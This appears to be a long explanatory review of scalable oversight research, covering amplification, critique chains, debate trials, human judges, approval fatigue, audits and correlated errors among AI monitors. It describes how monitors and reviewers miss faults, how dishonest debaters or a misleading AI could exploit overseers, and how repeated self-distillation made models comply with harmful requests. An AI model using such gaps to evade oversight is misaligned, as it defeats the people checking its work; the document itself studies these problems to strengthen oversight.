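| Levels | Questions in the tree | Whole tree right, 1% error per question | Whole tree right, 0.01% error per question |
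|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95.1% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 21 | 81.0% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 85 | 42.6% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 341 | 3.2% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 1,365 | 0.0001% | 87.2% |

The five-level tree would need an error rate of about one in 13,000 per question to be right 90% of the time. Distillation does not remove the problem, because a model that learned to reproduce the tree's answers exactly would also reproduce its errors.

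Real trees may do better than this, because some subquestions matter little and a person may notice when two answers conflict. In the 2018 experiments, the program gave a special "don't know" answer when the replies were inconsistent. Asking several copies the same subquestion and taking a vote can also help, if they don't all make the same mistake. A model trained on many examples may also learn a general rule that fits the correct answers better than the scattered wrong ones. This may partly explain why accuracy in the 2018 experiments fell only slightly from one level to the next.

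An experiment by EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, found a much steeper decline. GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems with nested brackets, either directly or one step at a time.

| Levels of nesting | Right when answering directly | Right when working in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Splitting the problem into steps helped more as the nesting got deeper. At one level, GPT-3 was right about four times as often as it was without steps, and at three levels about eleven times as often. But more than 80% of its answers at three levels were still wrong, because a single bad step ruins the answer. A method can therefore greatly improve on a model's own answers and still be too unreliable to oversee. GPT-3 is a very old model, and current ones make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, so the way accuracy falls with depth is more informative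 than the percentages.

### Recursive reward modelling

Judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used this idea to propose a form of amplification in which assistants help a person rate work. The person's ratings train a reward model, which trains the next agent. That agent can help the person rate the work of a more capable one, and so on.

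For example, someone who wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels can't read every draft. Assistants could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar, and the person could then rate the novel from their reports. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so developers can train the assistants first.

The person has to ask about everything that matters. If nobody evaluates some aspect of the work, the new agent may change that aspect in any way that improves its score elsewhere. In the billing example, an agent rated only on speed, readability and test results has no reason to avoid the payment fault. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list things to evaluate and another could point out what the list omits. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

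As the agents improve, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and works with more abstract reports. People still give feedback at every stage of recursive reward modelling, so Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) overstate the change when they write, in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, that the method removes people from the loop entirely after the first round. But a person who can only approve what the assistants report may not be contributing much.

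### Summarising books in parts

In the largest early test of these ideas, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level, and the researchers used those choices to train the model further.

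People judging an upper-level summary read only the shorter summaries it was based on, so nobody had to read the whole book. Requiring that would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. People could also trace a doubtful statement in the final summary back through the lower-level summaries to the passage it came from.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020 and had two people read each book. On a scale from 1 to 7, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average and often read like lists of events.

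Errors built up as the model combined summaries into a summary of the whole book. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level, where people judged only how well the model had used the text it was given. More training at the upper levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening sections of books and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues think one cause may be that each round of training changes the lower summaries, so the input at the upper levels is unlike anything the model has trained on. Amplification could have the same difficulty, since its assistants also change in every round.

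Splitting the book also removed context that the model needed. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and hints of growing resentment may each be too small to include in a chapter summary. Monitors that summarise an agent's work can lose details in the same way.

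Wu and colleagues left out distillation, which would have meant training a model to summarise a book in one step. That model would have needed to read much more text at once. The project was therefore a good test of whether people can supervise work in parts, but not of whether a model can learn to do the whole task in one step.

### Critiques of critiques

A person who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 people who had bachelor's degrees. Two people answered a multiple-choice question. A critic read both answers and gave a third answer. A second-order critic read the answers and two critiques, and a third-order critic also read two second-order critiques.

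The method is related to amplification because each level builds on the work of the level below. But Wen and colleagues consider it closer to debate, since it follows one line of argument instead of answering every subquestion. Unlike a judge in a debate, a critic can reject both sides.

The table gives results for the two subjects that went as far as third-order critiques. The last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote among seven separate answers, which takes about as much work as one third-order critique.

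| Subject | One answer | Critique | Second order | Third order | Vote of seven answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 57.0% |
| Maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 85.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the extra work. In maths, a vote without any critiques achieved more than 70% of the gain. Second-order critiques had an even smaller advantage. Across five subjects, they were 0 to 4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among ordinary critiques that took the same effort. With only 64 questions per subject, 4 points is fewer than three questions.

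In another experiment, people judged the answers and critiques of AI models that were better than they were at the task. On hard maths questions, people alone were right 43.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B was right 63.3% of the time. People who read the model's answers before giving their own were right 68.8% of the time, and this rose to 70.3% when they also read its critiques. With a further level of critique, it fell to 65.6%. Across two subjects and two models, people were more accurate than the AI output they had just read in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the further level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of four cases. This suggests that people can improve on a stronger model's work, but that adding levels of critique doesn't reliably help.

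The method worked poorly when AI models did everything. In most cases, critiques at any level did little to improve on the model's first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B read one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, and the smaller Gemma 2 9B did so 42.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, Qwen gave a right answer 1.1% of the time. These models are fairly weak by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better critics. But amplification would rely on models being good critics, because AI assistants do most of the work in its upper levels.

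### Do hard questions split into separate parts?

The billing change shows why this is hard to answer in general, since splitting a question well takes some of the expertise that amplification is supposed to supply. If the change contains 200 functions and the engineer assigns one assistant to each, every assistant may correctly report that its function works, because the payment fault appears only when two functions run at once. Checking every pair would find the fault but take 19,900 checks, and checking every group of three for a fault involving three functions would take more than a million. An engineer who knows about this kind of fault can ask only about functions that change the same record, which might leave a dozen pairs.

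Early experiments tested whether such splitting works with people. This approach is called factored cognition, which means solving a problem through small tasks that make sense on their own. In late 2018, 103 programmers worked in relay on maths problems that required code. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

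The participants spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and the code still had a one-line bug at the end. One participant recalled that on some problems, reading the notes took the full ten minutes. Progress was easier when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

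The relay experiment was rough because the players were new to this way of working and many of the problems had only a few players. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players but drew no broader lesson. Working in sequence also differs from working in a tree, where each person has a separate question.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the tree. Experts read film reviews and wrote claims about them, some true and some false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw only one step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

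The judges' accuracy on 49 claims rose from 55% with no argument to 65% with one level of argument and 69% with two. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave an accuracy as low as 55% with two levels. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Even under the best rules, the judges accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims.

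The mistakes show that splitting a task can lose context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant as insults to immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review made this clear, but no short quotation did. A judge with the whole review could probably have spotted the error in a minute.

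### Letting models do the splitting

If people are poor at splitting questions, models could do it for them. Christiano and colleagues expected this once the model was capable enough. They also argued that splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn from ten copies working together even if they are only 10% better than one copy alone.

That condition may become harder to meet as the capability gap widens. A person who chooses poor subquestions for a much stronger model could produce a worse answer than the model would have given alone, and training on that answer would make the model worse. If the model chooses the subquestions instead, the answers may improve, but the person has less control over what the model leaves out.

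Mai and colleagues propose a design of this kind. A strong model splits a task, a weaker but trusted AI solves and judges each part, and the strong model puts the parts together. The design relies on the whole being acceptable if every part is, which Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation. In their example of how this can fail, an agent has to book a restaurant that suits several people. Asking for preferences, finding a restaurant everyone likes and booking a table are each harmless. But if the agent books every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one they all like, it makes many unnecessary reservations.

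Splitting a task more finely may not prevent such failures. As the parts become simpler, more of the difficulty lies in combining them, which nobody judges. Mai and colleagues therefore recommend making each part about as hard as a person can check and limiting how the model may combine the parts, though they did not test this design.

Few tests of amplification date from 2026, and the closest is *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026). Its agent breaks a complex task into a tree of small decisions. A non-expert chooses or ranks options at each one, and the agent uses those preferences in later decisions. This helps people explain what they want without understanding the whole task. It is less useful for finding a hidden fault, because a person can't express a preference about a problem that never appears among the options.

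No experiment published in 2026 seems to run the full loop of splitting, combining, distilling and repeating on realistic questions, while debate had several new theoretical results and at least two reinforcement learning experiments that year. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks can usefully be split as an open question, and warns that the parts can lose context or be poorly specified.

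### Does distillation preserve the intended behaviour?

Even if people and models split questions well, the distilled model might not behave like the team it learned from. The closest recent evidence comes from self-distillation, where a model learns to answer as it would have with extra text in its prompt, then becomes the teacher for the next round. Amplification also trains a model to do alone what it previously did with help, but that help comes from a person and other copies of the model.

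Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with models that refused or answered safely when given 20 harmful requests. They repeatedly distilled the models on their own replies to these requests, with a harmless cue such as the word "Excellent" as the extra text. On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, Qwen3 14B's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. Adding the cue to the original models' prompts had not made them more compliant.

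The effect was stronger in larger models. Performance on maths and on following instructions stayed intact, so a developer who tested only those abilities would not have noticed the problem. A simulated user who praised the model's refusals also caused a milder form of the effect. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause it, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found particular harmless requests that did.

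No person oversaw the training in these experiments, and someone who saw the model begin to comply could have stopped it. In amplification, however, the imitator H′ produces most of the training answers, so people would see only a sample. Inspecting what goes into training may also not be enough, since the cue and the first replies in these experiments were both harmless.

More reassuringly, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that when a model was trained repeatedly on its own outputs, its traits usually stayed the same or faded. When a trait did grow stronger, the model's outputs also tended to get worse, and the growth generally disappeared with a different random seed. The results may differ because self-distillation adds a cue that pushes the model in the same direction every round. In amplification, people who split questions and combine answers in a consistent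 way might have a similar effect.

Repeated distillation can also make agents less capable. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, studied agents whose performance collapsed over successive rounds. They focused training on the steps where the extra information most changed the teacher's predictions, and tried to preserve the teacher's behaviour as each student became the next teacher. After three rounds in two simulated environments, success rates were on average 22.5 percentage points higher than with the same methods without these changes.

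Restarting from the original model in each round may prevent unwanted traits from building up. In one version of the experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, this stopped traits from growing stronger. A developer using amplification could likewise train a fresh copy of the original model on each round's combined answers. This would take more training, because each copy would have to relearn everything from earlier rounds, and it would not remove errors already in the answers.

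## What does each approach still need from people?

Monitoring, debate and amplification all reduce the checking people do, but each still relies on people to decide what counts as good work. In debate and amplification, models learn from those decisions, so a mistake people make consistently can spread to answers no one reads.

| Approach | What people do | What models take over | What a consistent human mistake causes |
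|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Decide escalated cases, set thresholds, audit what the monitors passed | Reading everything and dismissing most cases | The same kind of fault gets through every time |
| Debate | Judge the disputed step, or supply judgements that a model judge learns from | Arguing, and often judging | Debaters learn to steer arguments towards the mistake |
| Amplification | Split questions, answer the simplest ones, combine the answers | Answering subquestions, and later splitting and combining too | The model learns the mistake and repeats it in later rounds |

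In monitoring, setting the threshold for human review is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many missed faults to accept to save an hour of a reviewer's time. According to UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, any consequential action prompted by an automated filter will eventually need a person to confirm it, and that person may often be unfamiliar with the code.

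In debate, the human role can be indirect. A small model did all the judging in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They explain that for work a program can't score, such as good writing or open-ended research, the only practical sources of reward are a model judge and a reward model trained on human feedback. Someone still has to collect some verdicts from careful people and check that the model's verdicts match them.

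Amplification gives people the most skilled work, and the 2018 experiments did not test whether they can do it.

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training but that researchers have hardly examined how people make them. The bottlenecks they list include biased judgement, limited attention and too little expertise to verify the work.

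### How well do people judge debates?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments. The questions came from ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal.

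Each participant then chose between two statements on a narrower point, such as whether the United States restricted an existing supersonic market in the 1970s or gave up on exploratory research. In the debate experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each, and the participant answered again.

| Format | Judges | Right before | Right at the end |
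|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

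The improvement was statistically significant for single judges who answered the question they had just seen debated, and for both kinds of vote. Of the 92 single judges, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. Consultancy, in which people heard from a lone adviser, raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy, since 16 people corrected themselves and 18 abandoned a correct answer.

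Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than these changes suggest, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct. The groups finished about nine points apart, but with so few people, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way.

Debate also did not fully overcome false beliefs. Among people who started with the wrong view of the general topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

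In all ten topics, the true view was that scientists had achieved something or were making progress, and the false view was that they hadn't or couldn't. A judge who just became more willing to believe in technical progress would have improved on every topic. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them, and none of the questions required following a long chain of reasoning. The results provide little evidence about whether people could judge a dispute over the billing change.

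### Model judges and panels

Models had mixed results after reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The larger models already knew most of the facts, so Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give models true or false beliefs about each topic. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly. With Claude Sonnet 4, it tended to strengthen whichever belief the prompt had given the model. But the prompt told models to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

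These results show that people gained more from debate than most of the models did, but not that people are better judges. GPT-5.2 without assigned beliefs was right far more often than any group of people. People did beat model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where neither could know the facts in advance.

Carro and colleagues formed the human voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate but never met as a group. Weighted voting gave more influence to people who reported more confidence. Individuals in the experiments that supplied these votes were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so weighted voting added roughly six points. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in a pooled sample, where 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgements reached that level of confidence.

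When people talked to one another, their accuracy barely changed from just after the debate, but their confidence rose by about five points. A company that wants a second opinion on an escalated case might therefore do better to collect verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

No panel design significantly improved the models' accuracy over the whole process, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the copies could keep their own opinions, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, more often than a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). The one encouraging result came from panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned personas, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, although the debate beforehand had not helped.

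### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It is a particular problem for overseers who know that the AI is usually right, because they expect to agree with it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model's help, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer.

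The cases that matter for oversight are the 192 where the model was wrong, and people got 72 of them right. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. So careful questioning caught the model's mistake in only about a fifth of the 192 cases, even though the instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it.

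Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but had no significant benefit overall. In a second study, people who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. On the exam questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some of their success may have come from answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

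### Mistakes that debaters can learn to find

Debaters can exploit mistakes that judges make consistently (judge hacking). Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which shows that such mistakes could let dishonest debaters win and suggests that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk.

Another approach is to change the rules of the debate. A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, the challenger commits to a rule that picks out no more than that share of questions. If the debate reaches one of them, the challenger can replace the human answer with any answer it chooses. With debaters of unlimited ability, the defender can win only if its argument would survive any such set of errors. A claim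 would usually fail if it depended on one human answer, but might succeed if it had several independent lines of support.

The human error rate, ε, depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters may bring them very unusual questions, and if half of those come from that 1%, people will be wrong half the time. Developers can see which questions the debaters bring, but they would have to measure human accuracy on those questions separately.

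A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. One reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Another option was to raise ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it a little, so that the safety margin depends on how large ε can be while the protocol stays useful.

Amplification could have a similar weakness. People answer its simplest questions, and a model that chooses those questions could drift towards ones that people get wrong.

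### Dividing the work between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined whether people can still add anything when the AI is better than they are on average. Raters had to classify 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common verdict.

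| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the sentences it is unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations to help the people | 91.3% |

People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. They judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so using people's answers improved accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

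People's accuracy depended heavily on the type of help they got. They over-relied on the AI when it showed its reasoning and verdict, doing better than unaided people on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. When people saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments, much like a one-round debate, made little difference either way.

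This division of work saves a lot of human time, but about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences it was confident about, which no person checked. The human checking was also fairly slow. At five or six ratings per sentence and about 15 ratings an hour, people would need roughly 100 hours to get 69 more sentences right than the AI did alone.

The best kind of help changed as raters improved. In a later round, the more experienced raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, compared with 75.1% in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its reviewers' tools still help them.

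The benefit could disappear if the capability gap widens. People might judge very few cases better than a more capable AI does, and an AI trying to mislead its overseers could report high confidence in the cases it wanted them to skip.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act. After dozens of harmless requests, people may start clicking "approve" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity describe it as a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause this fatigue, or to hide harmful actions behind innocent-looking summaries.

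More agents make the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for activity that outpaces human reviewers, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past them. A company might therefore have no sign that its reviewers have stopped reading.

Anthropic's data on agent use is more reassuring. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt agents more often. They may be saving their attention for the steps that need it, though the data doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right steps.

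In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing an agent gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, that operators of a reliable machine get little practice at taking over from it. They add that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work in training, a tired reviewer's quick approvals will reward agents for confident, easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely.

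Their suggested remedies include regular breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having reviewers record their own opinion before they see the agent's recommendation. The person who approves a change should not benefit from its approval. Mitchell and her co-authors drew on earlier research but did not test these remedies on people overseeing agents. Some also have drawbacks. For instance, tracking how long each review takes could reveal fading attention, but it is a form of workplace surveillance.

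Planting known errors among the cases is one of the more promising remedies, because it measures attention directly. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case sees about 48 in an eight-hour day. If one case in 20 contains a planted error, the reviewer will see 50 of them in about a month. If the reviewer catches 40, the true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. The estimate applies to real faults only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot.

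Planted errors might also help reviewers concentrate. UK AISI notes that attention is hard to sustain when nearly every case is fine, and it has called for trials of ways to counter this.

### Do people still understand the work?

Breaks and planted errors help only if reviewers can recognise a fault when they are alert. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for AI-written research still understand it. In the open-source AI projects they analysed, codebases had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

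An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for about 90 minutes. The people being questioned can use AI tools to find and display material but not to work out answers. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they carried out the work. The standard for understanding the results is somewhat lower, and nobody has to explain a model's internal workings beyond what the field knows.

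If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands that work. A team that failed repeatedly would temporarily lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no disciplinary action, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

The audits sample work in the hope of detecting a general loss of understanding. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

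1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 random audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Like audits of unflagged transcripts, random sampling can reveal a widespread problem but is unlikely to find the one badly understood change that matters.

Bodkin and colleagues support one part of the idea with a 1996 experimental study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and deferred less to automation. The audits are still a proposal. They would need auditors with expert knowledge and months of access to a company, and such people are scarce. Passing an audit would not prove that the work is correct. The engineer responsible for the billing change could explain its design, tests and every decision behind it, and still not know that it fails when two payments arrive at once.

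## When can a majority vote stand in for a better judge?

A majority vote can stand in for a better judge when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong on the question and the judges tend to make different mistakes. Both conditions often hold for slips, such as miscopying a number. They fail when the mistake comes from a gap in knowledge that all the judges share, and extra votes then make a wrong verdict look more certain.

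Voting is attractive because running a weak model five times usually costs far less than building a stronger one. It can also be used in monitoring, debate and amplification. Several monitors can read the same transcript, a judge can give several verdicts on the same debate, and several assistants can answer each subquestion in amplification.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for voting goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two answers, each judge has the same probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. As the panel grows from a single judge, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above 50% and falls toward zero if p is below 50%.

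With five judges, the majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Judges | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 75.3% | 24.7% |

Majority voting helps less when judges tend to be wrong about the same kind of case, even if their average accuracy is high. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time about ordinary code changes but only 40% of the time about changes that handle simultaneous payments, which make up a fifth of the total. Each judge is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 99.1% of the time about ordinary changes and 31.7% of the time about payment changes, or 85.7% overall. It would be right 94.2% of the time if each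 judge were 80% accurate on every change. With eleven judges, overall accuracy drops to 84.9%. A very large panel gets nearly every ordinary change right and nearly every payment change wrong, so its overall accuracy is about 80%, the same as a single judge's.

The judges in this example never confer. Their mistakes coincide because they all find the same changes hard.

### What correlated votes are worth

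Error correlation, written ρ, is the degree to which judges make the same mistakes. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's, and 1 if the judges are wrong about exactly the same questions. In the code example it is 0.25. When every pair of judges has the same correlation, K votes are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey sampling, where five people from one household tell a pollster less than five strangers do. Five votes at a correlation of 0.7 are worth 5/3.8, or about 1.3. A thousand would be worth about 1.4, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ.

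Repeated votes from one model can be even more alike. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models several times which of two answers was better, using 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. The correlation between a model's repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes were therefore worth barely more than one independent vote for a Qwen3 model, and 1.3 to 1.4 for a MiniMax model. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

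Using different models helps less than one might expect. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave small models the correct answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions and had them mark responses. They formed every possible three-judge jury from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best member, a difference well within the margin of error. If its members' mistakes had been independent, the jury would have been right about 96.8% of the time.

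*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with larger models. Nine judges from seven developers decided how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

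Some of those mistakes may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. But even where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Giving more weight to accurate judges hardly helped. The most correlated pair of judges was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer can't assume that judges from different companies will make different mistakes.

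Knowing how correlated the mistakes of each pair of judges are is also not enough to tell how often the majority will be wrong, as Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Suppose three judges are each right half the time, and no two have correlated mistakes. If either one or all three of them are wrong on each question, and the four possible combinations are equally likely, the majority is right 75% of the time. If instead either none or two of them are wrong on each question, again with the four combinations equally likely, the majority is right 25% of the time.

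Voting can never recover an answer that no judge gave. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems and found that all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations implied. No vote among those models could have scored above 94.8%, though this estimate is rough because it rests on so few problems. Chen also found that a varied group of models still did better than repeated samples from one model when the models were about equally good.

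### Should one monitor's flag be enough?

A company with several monitors has to choose how many must flag a transcript before a person reads it. Suppose each of three monitors catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and 1,000 of the company's million daily transcripts are bad. The table's correlated case assumes that the monitors all give the same verdict on 70% of transcripts and give independent verdicts on the rest, so ρ is 0.7.

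| Rule | Real cases caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Real cases caught, ρ = 0.7 | False alarms, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 800 | 9,990 | 800 | 9,990 |
| Any of three flags | 992 | 29,671 | 858 | 15,894 |
| At least two of three flag | 896 | 298 | 829 | 7,082 |

If the monitors are independent, the majority rule catches more than a single monitor and removes 97% of the false alarms, but it removes only 29% when the correlation between monitors is 0.7. The "any flag" rule catches the most in both cases, but gives people much more to read.

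The majority rule can also discard a correct flag. If only one monitor accounts for simultaneous payments and flags the billing change, the other two will outvote it. For rare and serious faults, it is usually safer to have a stronger model check anything that any monitor flags.

With two monitors and an "any flag" rule, a fault gets through only when both miss it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

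p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts. Two monitors that each miss 10% of faults will both miss 1% if they are independent and 7.3% if the correlation is 0.7.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, mostly using classifiers that read the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore look first at its accuracy.

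### A million steps without an error

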